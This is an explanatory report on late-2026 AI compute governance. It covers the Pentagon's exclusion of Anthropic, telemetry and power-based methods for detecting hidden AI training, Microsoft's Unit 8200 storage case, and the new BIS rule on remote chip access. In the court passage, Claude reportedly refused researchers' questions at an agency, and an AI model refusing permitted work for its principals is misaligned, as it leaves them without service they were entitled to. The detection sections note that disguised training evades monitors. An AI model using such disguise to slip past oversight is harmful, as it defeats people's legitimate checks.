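The Pentagon had based its action on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national-security system. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her order permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

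The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's action under it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about a refusal during active operations. It also held that the statute did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

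The rulings affect what the Pentagon can learn from its contractors. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a contractor need not remove Anthropic's products or certify anything until a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The duty to search therefore depends on individual contracting officers, and a contractor that has received no written instruction may never have checked whether it uses the products.

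Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision has been reported, so at the start of December 2026 the exclusion under the second statute still stands and the one under the first remains blocked.

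It is unclear whether any part of the Pentagon still uses Claude. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, was asked about this on CNBC on 20 November. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. His answer does not rule out that an office was still using Claude to summarise reports, with or without an exemption, seven weeks after the deadline.

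## What a cloud provider can tell about its customer's work

A cloud provider seldom has to ask what it has rented out, because it needs the details to bill the customer, whereas the Pentagon had to ask its contractors where they used Claude. Providers don't normally open a customer's files unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or they need to fix a fault, so most of what they know about the customer's work comes from billing and other records of the customer's use.

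### Records a provider already has

| Record | What it can reveal | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details, IP addresses, login times | Who opened the account and roughly where they work | A customer can fake much of this |
| Billing data: chip type, number of chips, hours, region | The most computing the customer could have done, and in which country | Very hard for a customer to alter |
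| Power draw and network traffic between servers | Which servers work together, and on what kind of job | A customer can change the pattern, usually at some cost in speed |
| Readings from each chip, such as how busy it is | How much of the rented capacity the customer uses | A customer can change the pattern, and only some providers collect the readings |
| Emails and support messages | Sometimes the purpose | Depends on what the customer chose to mention |
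| The customer's code and data | The purpose in detail | Providers normally do not look |

Heim and colleagues compiled most of these categories from providers' privacy policies and from interviews, including six with commercial providers.

A cloud provider's most reliable records show how much computing a customer uses, because a customer can't easily use 256 chips and be billed for 20. Records of who the customer is are less reliable, since a customer can give a false address or buy through a reseller. This is one reason some governments require providers to verify their customers' identities. The provider may learn what the work is for only from a support message, such as an engineer's report that software for transcribing radio traffic keeps crashing.

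### From a bill to an amount of compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has run. The simplest method needs only the bill, because multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's peak rate gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. For the signals unit's lease of 256 H100s, that maximum is just under 2 × 10²⁴.

A provider that reads the chips' counters can measure utilisation instead of assuming the 40% that gave 8 × 10²³ operations. If the counters showed that the unit left the chips idle at weekends, the estimate would fall to about 5.6 × 10²³. Power draw gives a rougher check, because idle chips still use electricity and consumption is not proportional to the work done.

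Either figure is the customer's total, which may cover one long training run, a dozen short ones or the operation of a chatbot. The customer may also have split a single job between several providers, each of which sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total, because a high rate for a few weeks could be one piece of a much larger job.

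### Training a model or running one

To train a model, the chips process a batch of data, work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors, and then adjust the parameters. When many chips share the job, they must exchange results before starting the next batch, so power use and network traffic tend to rise and fall in a regular cycle. Running a finished model involves only the first step. Requests arrive irregularly, and the servers usually exchange more data with external networks than during training.

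Training a model uses roughly three times as much energy per token as running it, because training adds a backward step that takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that this makes training hard to conceal completely.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers can probably recognise large-scale training. They cited a classifier that had told apart AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95% accuracy, but doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Several newer tests are broader, but none fully resolves this doubt.

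Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to tell whether a task was training an AI model, using nine routine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings by running 162 different tasks on nine types of chip, from a laptop GPU to servers with eight B200s. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. It also worked on types of chip it had not seen before, with over 99% accuracy on undisguised tasks. The method depends on the readings being genuine. A provider that controls the server's basic software has some assurance of that, but an outside inspector relying on the provider's word would not.

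An accuracy of 98% can still produce many false alarms. The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs. At the same rates, it would catch 99 of them but also flag about 300 innocent jobs, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore enough reason to question a customer, but hardly enough to report a university to the authorities. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what a large job is for, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and following up when the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

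Network records can show how many chips are working on the same job. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in use since October 2024 on a large training platform, whose customers do not tell the operator how they divide up their machines. The records list which machine sent data to which, when and how much, but not the data itself. The system groups chips that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. In the paper's evaluation, it used one minute of records to correctly identify every training job and how each job divided its work among the chips. But the platform is for training, so the system never had to distinguish training from running a model.

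Power measurements from outside the chip have also produced good results, under narrower conditions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. They tested only one chip, so nobody knows yet how well the method works on others.

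*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one meter for a whole site could do the same. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases, when the operator didn't try to hide them. The data came from a simulation in which one job accounted for 90% of the AI chips' peak power. A lease of 256 chips in a data centre with 20,000 similar ones would account for little more than 1%, so a site meter is poorly suited to finding a province's lease. It also responds to any other load with a rhythm similar to that of AI training.

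An ordinary job log is much less informative. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of running language models on shared clusters, examined scheduler records of 500,000 jobs. The records listed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it used. Only 903 jobs, fewer than one in 500, could be identified as using a common type of program for serving language models. The researchers could have searched users' job scripts for more but chose not to for privacy reasons. Jobs on a single H100 or A100 made up 81% of demand on the cluster, and such jobs produce no traffic between chips to analyse.

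Most of these methods work less well when somebody disguises the job. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues tested disguised training and found some forms much harder to detect, although disguise generally made the training slower or more expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distinguishing training from inference may become less useful, because developers increasingly improve models after the main training run and use more computation to produce each answer.

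Even a correct classification does not reveal the customer's purpose. Servers that each run their own copy of a model look much the same to the provider whether the customer is searching radio traffic or summarising patients' notes.

### Unit 8200 moves its recordings to Azure

*Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports on a late 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit. According to the article, Sariel won Nadella's support for a plan to give the unit its own separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people, and the Guardian published it on 6 August 2025 together with the Israeli-Palestinian publication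 +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

The unit wanted more storage because, according to sources in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, military servers alone could not hold Israel's intelligence on millions of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Microsoft engineers, some of them former members of the unit, helped it use the cloud from its own bases.

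The system had been storing calls since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* relays the Guardian's report that officers could replay and analyse recordings of ordinary mobile calls, and that intelligence sources said the unit used them to prepare airstrikes and identify targets in Gaza. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. It was unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

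Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response* records that Microsoft told the Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store. Microsoft also said that nobody had told Nadella. But Hasnain's *‘A million calls an hour’* quotes a passage from the Guardian's report about documents suggesting that Microsoft's engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio files. Some staff in Israel also appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve.

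Both accounts could be true, since an engineer in Israel may have known a good deal that never reached anyone at headquarters with the authority to stop the project. According to The Decoder's summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, and several managers reportedly left too.

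### What Microsoft found without opening the files

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. The Associated Press had reported on internal Microsoft data that linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the military but said the review had found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure to target or harm people, according to Value The Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

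After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which brought in technical consultants. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the findings so far in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers had read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

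Microsoft then disabled some subscriptions belonging to a unit of the defence ministry, including some storage and AI services. It did not end its business with the ministry, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith's message did not name the unit. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service by storing the surveillance data on Azure.

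By early June 2026 the company had published a final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The company also announced five follow-up steps:

- It will improve its human-rights checks before signing national-security contracts.
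- It will re-examine how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security as circumstances change.
- It will give employees more guidance on what customers may do with its products and when to raise questions.
- It will offer employees more ways to report concerns, including anonymously.

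The step on clearances may be the most relevant to monitoring. An employee with an Israeli clearance could know what a project is for but be legally unable to tell a manager abroad. The summary does not state that this happened here. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) criticises the summary for omitting the departures at the Israeli subsidiary, and notes that there is still no answer on what the files contained or how the military used them.

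Much of the financial evidence must have existed before the Guardian published anything, since Microsoft had been billing for the storage. The May review had examined whether the technology harmed people, which is a different question from whether the unit was storing intercepted calls. Smith also said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining itself. It seems the company's records could support a specific allegation but had not led anyone at headquarters to make one.

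### What the Israeli government knew

Microsoft says its customer is Israel's defence ministry, with which it had a standard commercial relationship. The ministry therefore knew it was buying from Microsoft, and by September 2025 it knew which services Microsoft was disabling. These facts don't show what the ministry's officials knew in 2022. They may have approved the whole project or seen only a growing cloud bill.

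Sariel's meeting with Nadella does not show whether his superiors had approved the storage of civilians' calls in Europe. If he wanted to hide the project from them, discussing it with the head of one of the world's largest companies would have been a risk. But he could have had only general permission to modernise the unit's technology. It is not publicly known whether the defence minister, the cabinet or a parliamentary committee knew about the storage.

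Later events don't help much either in establishing when the ministry learned about Unit 8200's project. In May 2026, JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* cited Globes as expecting the ministry to seek to renew important Microsoft contracts, probably on a smaller scale. That suggests the ministry still valued the services, but it could have learned about the project at any time before then.

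### The four questions for Unit 8200

Microsoft has acknowledged its business with the ministry. The contract alone would have identified the ministry as the buyer, but connecting particular services to Unit 8200 required subscription records, leaked documents and people with inside knowledge.

Public figures exist for the size of the storage but not of the AI services, whether in chips, GPU-hours or minutes of audio transcribed. Besides the 11,500 terabytes of military data, Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud*, a Greek news item relaying the Guardian, reports up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls stored in the Netherlands. Standard digital telephone audio uses 8,000 bytes a second, so that is enough for almost 280 million hours of speech, or several times more if the unit compressed it. A register that counted only leased AI chips might have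 missed the arrangement.

Business records could show that a military customer was storing a great deal of data and using AI services, but not necessarily why. A bill for translating intercepted calls could look the same as one for translating foreign newspapers. The evidence that the stored files were civilians' phone calls, and that officers used them to choose targets, came mainly from intelligence sources and leaked documents. Microsoft has published no finding about the contents.

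### Project Nimbus and the right to refuse

Microsoft could disable the services because its ordinary terms of service applied to the ministry. The unit could also take its data to another provider. After the August report, it moved the recordings out of the European Union, and sources told the Guardian that it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services.

Amazon and Google supply the Israeli government, including its military, under a different kind of contract, called Project Nimbus. They won it in 2021, and it is reportedly worth $1.2 billion. Microsoft is not part of it. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents that described two unusual terms. One reportedly prevents the companies from suspending or restricting an Israeli government body's access, even if the body breaks their terms of service.

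The other concerns foreign courts and investigators, who sometimes order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The companies would reportedly have to alert Israel anyway, by making a payment that encodes the dialling code of the country that issued the order. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States (+1), and 3,900 shekels would indicate Italy (+39).

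Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else, and said its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern the contract. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty of confidentiality when it receives a binding order. Israel's finance ministry rejected the suggestion that it makes companies break the law. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Google's terms override the reported ban on suspending services.

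It is also not publicly known whether Unit 8200's recordings were moved to Amazon, or whether the Nimbus contract would cover them. If it does cover them and its reported terms are accurate, Amazon could find in its billing records everything that Microsoft found and still have no contractual right to switch off the service. If a Dutch prosecutor then secretly ordered Amazon to hand over the records, Amazon could alert Israel to the order under those terms by paying it 3,100 shekels.

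## Customer checks on rented compute

Microsoft examined Unit 8200's storage only after the press had reported on it. A customer check, often called know-your-customer or KYC, happens earlier. The provider establishes who a customer is when the service starts and, in some versions, tells a government. Banks have long had to run such checks so that criminals can't hide behind accounts in other people's names.

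### A banking rule for chips

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They want the US government to require checks from companies that rent out AI compute, in roughly these steps:

1. The government and the industry agree on a threshold of compute, high enough to leave most customers alone, and the government revises it as the technology changes.
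2. Providers verify the identity of customers whose use would cross the threshold.
3. Providers keep records on these customers and report the high-risk ones to the government.
4. The government builds up enough technical staff to run and enforce the scheme, and persuades other countries to adopt matching rules.

Egan and Heim argue that controls on rented compute can be more precise than controls on chip sales. A government can hardly take back a chip that has left the country, but a provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. A government could therefore let a foreign laboratory rent a few hundred chips but not ten thousand.

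The scheme is for companies building the most advanced models, and it would miss most of the deals that public bodies make. A threshold low enough to cover the hypothetical signals unit's 256 H100s would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories. If an Indian state rented 10,000 chips from an American provider, the report would go to the US government, and India's national government would learn of the lease only if American officials told it.

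### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) describes two duties that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. Providers would have to verify each customer's identity and record at least the name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to run the account. They would also have to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

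Only the reporting duty would have depended on the size of the job. The identity check would have covered both a Brazilian university renting eight chips and a company renting eight thousand. Providers would also have had to certify every year that their resellers were running the same checks, investigate failures, and drop resellers where appropriate. Of all the US schemes, this one would have done the most to identify small buyers and those using resellers, but only among customers of American providers.

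The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reporting duty. He left in place the 2021 order that called for the identity checks, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS, the export-control agency, control remote access to a chip much as it controls the shipment of one. The bill would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate approves it first.

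### The rule of November 2026

BIS went ahead without the act, and its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule is already binding on companies, but BIS may still revise it. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over issuing it.

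The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to ship listed AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the shipper knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran (called "restricted companies" here). Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The usual licence exceptions don't apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

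Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 chips each, cross the threshold, as do 758 H100s, which would cost about $18.6 million a year to rent at $2.80 per GPU-hour. National Law Review points out that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let a customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

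TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a lease lasts. A restricted company could rent 757 H100s for three years and stay just below the threshold, while renting 758 for one day would cross it. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations over the three years, nearly three times the EU's threshold.

### One customer or all of them together?

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same Malaysian data centre. Each lease comes to about 4.75 million TPP, and the three total about 14.2 million. The data centre is over the threshold only if BIS adds the three leases together.

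The wording that lawyers quote from section 744.24 points towards counting restricted customers' compute together, but does not expressly require it. The wording refers to what a data centre "is providing or will provide", and WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, which makes most sense if BIS counts those customers together. But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the access as going to "a company", which would allow a separate count for each. Until BIS clarifies this, a data centre would be unwise to rely on separate counts.

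BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one. A digital link is enough, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by putting half of a customer's chips in another building on the same network. But a customer that rented 500 H100s from each of two unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold at both.

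### Chips that are already installed

The rule can also apply to chips long after delivery. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the data centre would need a licence before starting the service, even if another company had imported the chips. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

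Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, in the rule's words, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP.

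It is also unclear which deals qualify for the 90 days, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. Tencent's plan to lease about 6,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale in Indonesia may be an example. If the chips were all H100s, they would total 95 million TPP, about eight times the threshold. If the contract was signed but the service had not started by 19 November, the data centre was not yet "providing" anything and would probably need a licence before starting.

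### The customer's customers

A restricted company can't avoid the rule simply by going through a reseller, because the threshold covers access "to or for" restricted companies. The rule's preamble goes further. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports, it covers an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. (BIS writes "super intelligence" where most people would write AI.)

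If a Singaporean start-up rented 800 H100s to train a model for a Chinese retailer, the data centre would need to take the retailer into account. Read literally, the preamble might also cover a company that only sells Chinese firms access to its chatbot. The data centre could hardly know about those sales unless the chatbot company checked its own customers and shared the results.

Private companies do much of the checking. BIS expects a chip exporter to obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks, keep it and produce it if asked. The checks must establish whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. This test is broader than one based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, it should identify a Malaysian company with a controlling Chinese shareholder even if the company's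 formal parent is in Kuala Lumpur. National Law Review quotes BIS as wanting to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

Exporters find it hard to sell to a data centre that declines to answer their questions, because BIS treats a refusal, or an inability to provide enough information, as a warning sign. If an exporter ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that it knew of a prohibited use.

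The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they need. For example, a data centre might have leased 1,000 chips to a reseller years ago without any right to ask who uses them. If it wants to buy more American chips, it now has a strong reason to negotiate for that right.

### An exclusion based on purpose

No licence is needed when a restricted company uses the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that a shop or social network uses exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exporter must still report the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate new content, so a Chinese retailer could use 5,000 H100s without a licence to rank shoes, but not to write descriptions of them.

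The exclusion depends on what the chips are used for, but billing data would look the same if the retailer switched them to training a chatbot at night. The provider would have to rely on the retailer's word or get permission to inspect its software.

### Which countries now need a licence?

The rule also requires a licence to send the listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then file monthly reports.

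According to National Law Review, these reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That would give BIS a fairly detailed record of chips entering, for example, an American company's data centre in Johor. But the reports cover shipments, so a lease signed two years later would not normally appear in them.

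American companies are exempt only from the country requirement. Oracle's reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in Southeast Asia would still fall under section 744.24, which has no exception for American operators.

Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list of destinations, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. Other law firms name only the five, most likely because the UAE requirement is not new. Morrison Foerster note that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, and the UAE has long belonged to one of them. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* also lists an easing of controls for the UAE in July 2026, which may account for the exception. If so, five countries have gained a licence requirement and the UAE has a modified version of an old one.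 The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Provinces, universities and military units

The rule covers only some of the relevant leases. In the examples below, the data centre has no other restricted customers and all the chips are H100s.

| Lease | Does it cross the threshold in section 744.24? |
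|---|---|
| Chinese company, 800 chips in Malaysia | Yes |
| Chinese company, 256 chips in Malaysia | No, at about a third of the threshold |
| Singaporean company, 800 chips in Japan, training a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Chinese province, 800 chips in Malaysia | Unclear |
| Chinese company, 800 chips in Virginia | No, because the rule covers only foreign data centres |
| Canadian province, 5,000 chips in Norway | No |

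The Chinese province is a difficult case because most of the law firms describe section 744.24 as covering "companies". A province is not a company in the ordinary sense, and neither is an army unit or, usually, a public university, though a cloud company owned by the province would be. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) uses "entities", which could include all of these bodies but may only be a looser paraphrase. The firms write for businesses and do not settle whether public bodies count.

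BIS may be able to use an older provision, section 744.23, which has been in force since 2023 and restricts exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. The word "entity" fits a province or university better than "company" does. BIS now reads the provision as covering a remote user that takes more than half of a data centre's compute. A Chinese province that rented most of a small Malaysian data centre could therefore fall under section 744.23 even if section 744.24 did not apply to it. If the province rented 800 chips out of 20,000, its share would be only 4%, well below that threshold.

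BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) also has separate sections on exports to military users and to military-intelligence users. These fit a Chinese signals unit better, and the military-intelligence section has no minimum TPP. But they were written for shipments, and BIS advised for years that renting out computing capacity is not a shipment. BIS could now argue that letting such a unit use installed chips is a change of end use, as it does under the new rule. American providers are more restricted than others, because another section restricts US persons from supporting foreign military-intelligence users, including through services.

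In May 2025 BIS also warned about AI training on rented compute. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS regards training a model for an entity based in China or another embargoed country as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trains such a model could be put on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. The warning could cover a university or a military unit, but it is about training, and the signals unit could instead download a finished model and run it.

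Chinese public bodies can also rent chips within China. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. In practice, the United States would be relying on a Chinese data centre to refuse service to China's army.

The rule changes very little for a public body in an unrestricted country. The Canadian province could rent 5,000 chips without a US licence. Since the ownership checks are supposed to cover all of a data centre's customers, the operator in Norway might ask the province who controls it and keep the answer. The chip exporter might then see that answer, as might BIS if it asked. But nobody would have to tell the Canadian government, so a register for the buyer's government would need a separate duty to notify that government.

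The exemption for data centres in the United States also leaves a good deal of compute outside the rule. National Law Review infers the exemption from the rule's repeated references to "foreign" data centres and from the fact that chips installed in Virginia have not been exported. Under the 2024 proposal, American providers would at least have had to identify the foreign customers using their data centres in the United States.

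### Does BIS have the power?

BIS advised in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover rented computing capacity, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the interim final rule. A company challenging the rule in court could ask why Congress needed to grant the power if BIS already had it.

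BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It can also argue that the rule requires licences for chips and servers, which it plainly may regulate, and that a change of end use within a foreign country has long counted as a transfer. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, so supporting the bill was not an admission that BIS lacked the power. This defence looks strong for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese tenants, but weaker for chips that a Malaysian company lawfully bought in 2024 and has never moved.

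The more heated dispute is about past exports. The preamble states that the phrase "for an entity" in section 744.23 has always covered chips exported to a data centre whose main remote user was a restricted company. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. If BIS is right, a data centre built in 2024 with one Chinese tenant using 60% of its compute may have involved illegal exports from the start. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about them.

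BIS does have an argument. Its older advice was about whether renting out compute is itself an export, while section 744.23 covers the earlier step of exporting the chips. A company plausibly ships chips "for" a tenant if it builds the data centre mainly for that tenant.

But BIS's own statements gave operators little warning of this. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that in June 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence for advanced chips destined for restricted companies anywhere outside the United States. The same guidance assured genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could reasonably have taken this as permission to continue. However, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement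 for Advanced Computing Items* says the assurance applied only to operators whose activities otherwise complied with the export regulations, so BIS can answer that it never covered a violation.

Disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but a company that discloses may concede a reading of the law that it could have contested.

### How would BIS find out?

BIS will mostly depend on documents from companies. A data centre tells the exporter about its customers, and the exporter keeps that information on file. A dishonest operator could leave out a tenant, or a tenant could use a local nominee to hide its real owner. The data centre might not detect this, and the exporter has even less direct knowledge of the tenants.

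The threat of losing future supplies gives BIS some influence over data centres it cannot easily inspect. An operator that buys new Nvidia chips every year has much more to lose by refusing to answer than one that already has all the chips it wants. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

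### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows how much customer checks might have to uncover. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers get round the export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Megaspeed had reportedly bought around $2 billion of Nvidia chips and had begun as part of a Chinese gaming business. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone was diverting the chips.

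In November 2026, The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, wrote that the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. No finding that the company broke the law appears to have been published. The same coverage links the company to an alleged Chinese spy, an allegation that would not establish who used the chips even if it were true.

Investigators in a case like this have to answer two questions. The first is whether the chips are still in the declared data centre or somebody has moved them to China. Inspectors can check this by counting chips on a site visit, and customer records are of limited help. The second is whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely while they stayed in the data centre. Answering this requires customer records, because a chip count can't show who used them.

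Remote use would not necessarily have been illegal. Under BIS's reading of the 2023 provision, legality depends largely on whether restricted companies were the buyers behind the chips or used more than half of the compute. Under the new rule, the threshold is 12 million TPP, regardless of its share of the data centre's compute. The ownership check would also matter for a company that started inside a Chinese business, because its current registered address may not show who controls it.

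### Nvidia's 51%

Earlier in November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The report does not make clear whether "business" means revenue or compute, or how Nvidia would check. If it means revenue, a data centre could keep its Chinese tenants' share down by charging them less per chip. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, can report on the condition of chips, but it would not identify the company behind a reseller's account.

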